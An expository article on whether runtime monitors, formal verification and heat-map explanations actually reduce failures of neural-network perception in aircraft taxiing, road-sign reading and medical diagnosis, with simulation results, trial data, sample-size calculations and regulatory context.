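The main test used 500 correct and 500 wrong classifications each for digits and signs. Explanation size was competitive with the baseline, the top softmax score, when each was used alone. A simple classifier using both measures distinguished wrong from correct classifications with 82% accuracy on digits and 73% on signs, compared with 50% for guessing. Without results for the same classifier trained on the softmax score alone, it is unclear how much explanation size added.

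They would also mean many false alarms in use. In the earlier example of 10,000 images with 200 wrong labels, a monitor that is right 73% of the time on both correct and wrong labels would catch 146 errors and raise 2,646 false alarms.

The test on unfamiliar inputs used greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs as inputs to the convolutional digit classifier. Explanation size separated the CIFAR-10 photographs from digits with an AUROC of 93% and the traffic signs from digits with an AUROC of 98%, better than the softmax score in both cases. But photographs are easy to tell from digits, and computing an explanation for this network takes 42 seconds.

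A monitor based on explanation size would also rate some errors as the most trustworthy answers. These wrong labels (0.3% on the ordinary digit classifier and 2% on one trained against attacks) held throughout the box, so their explanations were empty. The monitor would give low ratings to attacked images that the ordinary classifier labelled correctly, because their explanations averaged 466 pixels, more than those of ordinary errors.

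### What the proof covers

The proof applies to one network, one image and one range of changes. It doesn't depend on whether the classifier's label is right, so if the classifier reads a 30 speed-limit sign as 80, VeriX finds pixels that keep the answer at 80.

Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, which divides an image into segments and selects those that seem sufficient for the label, without a proof. They kept each explanation from Anchors and replaced the rest of the picture with parts of other images, 1,000 times per explanation. The label stayed the same every time for only 15 of 100 sign explanations. They list VeriX at 100%, but its guarantee for signs covers only changes of up to 0.5% to the remaining pixels. It doesn't cover a new background, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

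The kept pixels also don't have to mean anything to a person. For one image of a 30 sign, VeriX kept 276 pixels, largely scattered over the background, while VeriX+ kept 117, mostly around the number. Both explanations are sufficient for the same network and image. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* describes the VeriX+ explanation as more sensible, and it does fix fewer pixels. But a developer who saw only that explanation might conclude that the classifier uses the number and not the background, which the proof doesn't establish.

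A small ε can even hide a shortcut. Suppose the sign classifier relies on a watermark. Changes of 1% can't erase the watermark, so the verifier may free all the watermark's pixels and return an explanation that lies entirely on the sign. The developer would need a much larger ε to cover removing the watermark, and the explanation may then grow to include most of the image. Pasting the watermark onto other signs tests for the shortcut more directly.

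## Evidence that failures fall in use

Developers add proofs, monitors and explanations to make a system fail less often. Testing whether a method does this requires comparing failures with and without it, in conditions as close as possible to real use. The table ranks the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images | How many wrong and correct labels a monitor flags | Whether the response to an alarm prevents harm |
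| Closed-loop simulation | Whether a simulated vehicle fails less often | Whether real scenes and faults resemble the simulated ones |
| Supervised trials | Whether real people or machines do better under observation | Rare failures, and behaviour when nobody is watching |
| Field data with a comparison group | Whether failures fall in use | Whether the result holds for other versions and places |

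Held-out images are labelled images that the developers kept out of training. In a closed-loop simulation, the network's output steers a simulated vehicle, so each decision affects the next camera image. A comparison group is a set of similar systems that operate without the method over the same period.

Proofs are hard to place in this ranking. A proof rules out certain failures completely, but the failure rate falls only if the system would have encountered the inputs covered by the proof in use.

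### From flagged errors to prevented failures

Suppose a system without a monitor fails at a rate r per journey. The monitor flags a share R of the errors that lead to these failures, and the system's response then prevents a share s of the flagged ones. The monitor also raises F false alarms per journey, and each response to a false alarm has a probability c of causing a failure itself. The new failure rate is

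$$r' = r\,(1 - Rs) + Fc$$

In an invented example, r is one failure per 100,000 journeys, R is 80% and s is 90%. If one journey in 100 has a false alarm and one in 10,000 responses to false alarms causes a failure, the rate falls to 0.38 failures per 100,000 journeys. If one in 1,000 of those responses causes a failure, the rate rises to 1.28, and the monitor makes the system less safe.

Tests on held-out images estimate R and F but not s or c, so there may be no improvement on the road even when the test results are excellent.

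### The taxiing aircraft with and without a monitor

The best-studied closed-loop case is the camera-guided taxiing aircraft described earlier, which uses Boeing's TaxiNet network. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes early flight-simulator tests, before later work added monitors. Each run lasted 30 seconds, with a different starting position and time of day, and Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

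Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed a monitor that reads hidden layers. They sorted 11,108 images into five classes of position and three of heading, and counted how often the TaxiNet network mistook each class for another. For example, the network correctly classified the heading in 67.5% of images where the aircraft pointed straight ahead. They then combined these error rates with a simple model of the controller and the aircraft's movement. They used a model checker, which calculates the probabilities of a random process's outcomes, to find the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far.

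The monitor checks the activations in three fully connected layers against rules for activations that tend to accompany a position error above 1 m or a heading error above 5 degrees. If an image matches a rule, the system discards it and reads the camera again. The system aborts after a set number of rejections in a row.

The monitor accepted 9,125 of the images, and heading accuracy on those was 76%, compared with 69.99% on the full set. The published counts imply that it rejected 1,143 of the 3,333 wrong headings, or 34%, together with 840 of the 7,775 correct ones. The classifier may have got the position wrong in some of those 840 images, so they may not all have been false alarms. The calculated probability of failure was lower with the monitor, but Păsăreanu and colleagues give the values only in graphs.

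The calculation assumes that each new image has the same 82.1% chance of passing, regardless of earlier results, so three rejections in a row would occur only 0.6% of the time. But a dirty lens affects every image, so real rejections would cluster and the system would abort more often. The model also treats classification errors as independent from one step to the next, while a real network may repeat its mistake until the view changes. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that they assume the images in operation come from the same distribution as their test images.

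Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, instead ran the flight simulator with a monitor that could stop the aircraft. They trained the perception network only on clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. For the monitor, they used an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, because it reproduces unfamiliar images poorly. The controller chose only movements from which the aircraft could still stop without leaving the runway.

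The alarm threshold is set from recorded faults, defined as position errors above 1.3 m or heading errors above 7 degrees. If there are 19 recorded faults, and the threshold is the lowest anomaly score among them, then a new fault under the same conditions is equally likely to take any rank among the 20. It therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring below the threshold. This bound requires no assumption about the distribution of the scores, but it weakens if the weather in use differs from the weather in the recordings.

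Sinha and colleagues used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. They set the permitted risk at 10% and observed no runway exits. They also simulated how each interrupted run would have continued without the alarm. Over 80% would have ended in failure, so up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary. This is direct evidence that the monitor and its response together prevented failures, though only in the simulator.

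### Wrong estimates that do no harm

A perception error doesn't always cause a system failure. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found starting positions where TaxiNet's estimate was far off but the aircraft recovered, and others where a small error eventually took it off the runway. In one case, the aircraft left the runway in the morning because it mistook a runway marking for the centreline, but stayed on at night, when the marking was too dark to see.

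They therefore trained a monitor on the outcome instead of the error. For each combination of position, heading, time of day and cloud cover, they estimated whether the aircraft would eventually leave the runway. This took about 15 hours of computing, compared with an estimated 70 days to simulate a million runs individually. They then labelled 240,000 training images as safe or unsafe and trained a separate image classifier on them. When the classifier raises an alarm, a simple fallback controller takes over. This cut the unsafe share by 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83%.

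More than half of the failures remained, and the false alarm rate depended heavily on the airport. Chakraborty and colleagues kept two runways out of the training data. On the San Francisco runway on clear evenings, the monitor flagged 99.9% of the unsafe images but classified only 72.3% of all images correctly, so it raised false alarms on more than a quarter of all images. On the Newark runway in clear weather, it missed 1.9% of unsafe images, nearly four times the 0.5% that the threshold was set to allow.

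They also tried an ensemble of five TaxiNet networks as a monitor. Ensembles had outperformed ThirdEye on the simulated road, but here the five networks sometimes all gave the same wrong estimate with high confidence. A monitor that works well on one vehicle therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

### Comparing the simulations

These studies define failure differently, so their failure rates aren't comparable.

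| Study | What counts as a failure | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | More than 8 m from the centreline, or turned by more than 35° | Graphs only | Lower, graphs only |
| Sinha and colleagues | 6 m or more from the centreline | Over 80% of interrupted runs | None at the 10% setting |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | 10 m or more from the centreline on one of the runways | 25.75% unsafe | 14.83% unsafe |

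The choice of limit can decide the result. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu (2022) also studied the taxiing task, with a monitor that can switch to a fallback. In their simulated runs without camera failures, almost no run stayed within 30 feet (9 m) of the centreline, about half stayed within 40 feet (12 m), and all stayed within 50 feet (15 m). All three limits are far looser than Boeing's 1.5 m. An assessor should ask who set the limit, and whether they did so before seeing the results.

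An advantage of simulation over road testing is that the same run can be repeated with and without the monitor. Six runs might fail without the monitor and succeed with it, while none do the reverse. If the monitor had no effect, a result this lopsided would occur only about 3% of the time. A comparison between two groups of real vehicles needs far more failures to provide equally strong evidence.

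Repeating a run doesn't by itself show that the alarm was useful, though. *Dual Stress* (2026) describes a monitor for a simulated vehicle that plans its own path, without an image classifier. The researchers repeated 85 scenarios with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and only three still ended in a crash. But a vehicle that brakes early for any reason is less likely to crash. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't yet run a matched control with identical braking at times when no alarm had sounded. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from the timing of the alarms.

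### Road signs and pedestrians in simulation

The evidence for sign classifiers is thinner. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects a convolutional classifier trained on GTSRB to a model of vehicles driving in a close convoy. Its monitor, SafeML, compares the colours of a new image with those of the training images for the predicted class. A Bayesian network, which combines uncertain information using stated probabilities, then estimates how dangerous the situation is.

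Without the monitor, the model still rated the convoy as fully safe after the classifier misread a speed limit. An alarm increased the probability of the most cautious state, in which the vehicles stop relying on the classifier, from about 4% to 54%. The monitor raised eight alarms in ten predefined cases, two of them for correctly classified signs.

The experiment demonstrates that an alarm can reach the part of the system that sets the speed, but it doesn't measure whether the convoy would crash less often. The jump from 4% to 54% follows from the probabilities in the Bayesian network, and the cases are too few and too deliberately chosen to give a rate. Arshadizadeh and colleagues leave the question of crashes to later work with more complex scenarios and real hardware.

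Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) give a much fuller account in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* of a pedestrian-braking system called SMIRK, which combines radar with a convolutional detector. An autoencoder monitors the detector and rejects detections that look unlike the training images, to keep the car from braking for objects that aren't pedestrians. The team published the software and the complete safety case, so outsiders can trace each claim to its test. The training images and the tests come from a simulator, and the argument covers only a narrow set of simulated conditions. SMIRK is a valuable worked example of a safety argument, but it provides no evidence that the monitor improved braking in a real car.

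### Formal methods in aircraft maintenance

The April 2023 report *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises an industrial trial of formal methods that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ran with the aircraft-equipment maker Collins Aerospace. The network in the trial estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, and ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance. The network doesn't classify images or act during flight.

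Kirov, Rollini and colleagues describe the verification of such an estimator in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023). The estimator is a deep convolutional network, so the methods resemble those for image classifiers. One property they check is stability, which limits how much a small change in the input may change the estimate. Another is monotonicity, which requires the estimate to move in the right direction as the measured condition of the bearing changes.

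They wanted these properties to hold for all inputs, but verified them only around the points of a test dataset. They left for future work how closely these local results approximate the global property. They combined a verifier that computes bounds with a search for counterexamples by simulation, because neither alone was enough for an efficient and reasonably complete analysis.

EASA concludes that formal methods can help to assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks. It does not list a fall in failures among the achievements. To show that failures fell, an airline would have to compare the number of bearings that failed before their planned replacement, and the number it replaced too early, with and without the verified estimator. If maintenance crews already ignored estimates that looked absurd,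 a proof of monotonicity could remove them without changing either number.

### Clinicians who saw heat maps

The strongest evidence about heat maps comes from a randomised experiment. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Some cases came with a prediction from an ordinary AI model, and others with one from a deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps with the predictions.

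Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| AI prediction | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians who saw heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased models (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heat maps may not have helped them resist the models' bad reasoning. Yet the heat maps for these models often marked places that had little to do with the disease, which a clinician could have noticed.

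A later experiment suggests that an explanation can increase trust in an AI's advice whether or not the advice is right. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations that mark a region of a chest X-ray with explanations that show similar past cases, in a study of 220 physicians. When the AI was right, the physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with marked regions and 85.3% with similar cases. When the AI was wrong, marked regions did not improve accuracy, which was 23.6% with them and 26.1% with similar cases.

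These experiments are stronger evidence than simulation in one respect, because real professionals made the decisions and what each of them saw was randomly assigned. But the cases were on a screen and no patient depended on the answer. A biased model could do less harm at the bedside, where a clinician can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague. It could also do more harm if the clinician is tired and has less time.

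### What a field comparison requires

A field comparison for the speed-limit display could use 1,000 cars with the same classifier and monitor. In half the cars, chosen at random, an alarm would blank the display. In the other half, the software would record the alarm but show the limit anyway. People who don't know a car's group would check a sample of its images, including images without alarms. Since the two groups would drive on similar roads in the same weather, any consistent difference in wrong limits shown would come from the response to the alarm.

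The number of failures determines how long this takes. Let N₀ be the expected number of failures without the monitor's response and N₁ the number with it. For a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting a halved rate at the 5% significance level, the numbers must satisfy approximately

$$\frac{1}{N_0} + \frac{1}{N_1} = \left(\frac{\ln 2}{1.96 + 0.84}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring an effect that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the response halves the failure rate and exposure is equal, N₁ is half of N₀ and the left side is 3/N₀. The right side is about 0.061, which gives 49 failures without the response and 25 with it. Detecting a reduction of one fifth would take about 355 failures without the response and 284 with it.

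A simpler calculation applies if a system has never failed. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper bound on p of about 3/n. If Sinha and colleagues' runs without an exit include all 900 tests, the bound is 0.33%, or one exit in 300 runs. This doesn't show that the monitor reduced failures, because an aircraft without it might also have had no exits.

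The table shows how the required exposure grows as failures become rarer.

| Failure rate without the monitor | Trials without failure to establish this rate as an upper bound | Trials per group to show that the monitor halves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 49,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4.9 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 490 million |

If each car passes 20 speed-limit signs a day and shows a dangerously wrong limit for one sign in 100,000, a comparison with 500 cars per group would take 490 days, which is feasible for a manufacturer. Crashes due to a wrong limit are much rarer, so a comparison that counts only crashes could take decades.

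The formula also assumes independent failures. If the classifier in every passing car misreads the same overexposed sign, 49 wrong readings may come from only a few signs. When failures occur in clusters of about five, the comparison needs roughly five times as many failures. During such a long trial, the manufacturer will want to update the classifier, and the result will then apply to a version that no longer exists. One solution is to update both groups at the same time and analyse each version separately before combining the results.

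None of the studies described here makes such a comparison in the field for proofs, hidden-layer monitors or heat maps. The closest results come from flight simulators and from clinicians who judged written cases. These results make a benefit plausible for some monitors, but don't provide a failure rate usable in a safety case.

### Accidents, recalls and fleet statistics

Accident reports can show that a missing safeguard would have helped. In March 2018, a test car from Uber's automated-driving group struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its label for her changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and with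 each change the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path.

Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled this while the automated system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking active, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 17. This is good evidence for an independent braking system, but weaker evidence for a monitor on the classifier. A monitor that looked for rapidly changing labels would probably have raised an alarm, but Uber's software delayed emergency braking by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, so an additional alarm might not have stopped the car in time.

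A single accident can show that a hazard exists but not how often it occurs. Recall notices and reports of medical-device failures have the same limitation, because they rarely include the number of times the device worked. They also omit the most relevant events, the accidents that a monitor prevented, which usually leave only an alarm in the system's own records. Outsiders could count these successes only if manufacturers published the records with enough information to judge whether each alarm was correct.

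Fleet-wide safety figures also can't isolate the effect of a monitor. Suppose crashes per kilometre fall by 30% in the year a manufacturer introduces one. In the same year, the manufacturer may have retrained the classifier, improved the brakes, updated the maps and stopped operating in snow, and a comparison between years can't separate the effects of these changes. Comparisons with human drivers are harder still, because those drivers may use other roads, at other times, in older cars.

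A study has to count the specific failure the monitor is supposed to prevent, because even a perfect comparison of total crashes would be too insensitive. If classification errors cause 5% of crashes and the monitor prevents half of those, total crashes fall by 2.5%. By the formula above, detecting that change would require about 25,000 crashes in the group without the monitor.

### What assessors ask for

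Regulators and standards bodies now accept several of these methods as part of a safety argument. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper gives guidance for machine learning that assists or works with people. Slides from ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, listed Issue 3 as open for comments by June 2026. EASA has also published the final report of a research project on approving machine-learning applications. The project examined whether training data are representative, how well networks generalise and how robust they are. Its findings will support EASA's work on binding rules.

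ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Under ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers artificial intelligence (AI) in road vehicles, developers are expected to present a safety case. The ISO/IEC 22440 series covers functional safety for systems that use AI in any industry. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, but leaves most requirements for cars and aircraft to the laws for those products.

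Acceptance by an assessor doesn't establish that a method reduces failures. In slides about the EASA project, Cofer (2023) describes formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance", meaning a developer could use them to satisfy a certification objective. A valid proof can satisfy a robustness objective even if the kinds of input changes it covers have never caused an accident. NASA (2024) lists evidence that is relevant and necessary for learned components in aircraft, but doesn't settle how much would be sufficient.

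Regulators cannot wait for 490 million landings before deciding whether to approve a system, so it isn't unreasonable for them to rely on good engineering practice, as aviation has long done where failures are too rare to count. But decades of operating experience give some reason to believe that the practices used for conventional software work. Hidden-layer monitors and proofs about image classifiers don't yet have such a record. An assessor who accepts them could make approval conditional on collecting field data, starting with a few systems in simple operating conditions.

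### False alarms, lost availability and misplaced trust

A monitor's benefit has to outweigh the loss of service it causes. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) measures the benefit as safety gain, which reflects the errors the monitor stops, and the loss as availability cost, which reflects the useful output lost through unnecessary interventions. For the three landing monitors that Dario and colleagues combined, the availability cost was about 0.3.

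The same loss has different consequences in different systems. A blank speed-limit display is a minor nuisance because the driver can read the sign. An aircraft that stops on a taxiway blocks the aircraft behind it, and its crew or a remote operator must then take over. At San Francisco, the detector by Chakraborty and colleagues would have triggered its fallback so often that an operator might well have switched the detector off. A field trial should also count how often people disable or ignore the monitor.

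Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row or by delaying the response, as Uber did. Both measures lower the share of failures that the response can prevent. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres during a one-second delay.

Misplaced trust is harder to measure than lost availability. The clinicians who followed the biased model did worse than they would have done alone, and the heat maps hardly helped. Drivers may also check road signs less often once they know that a monitor is checking the classifier. If they used to notice half of the wrong speed limits and now notice a quarter, the share they miss rises from 50% to 75%. The monitor would then have to stop a third of the wrong limits to bring the number they miss back to its earlier level.
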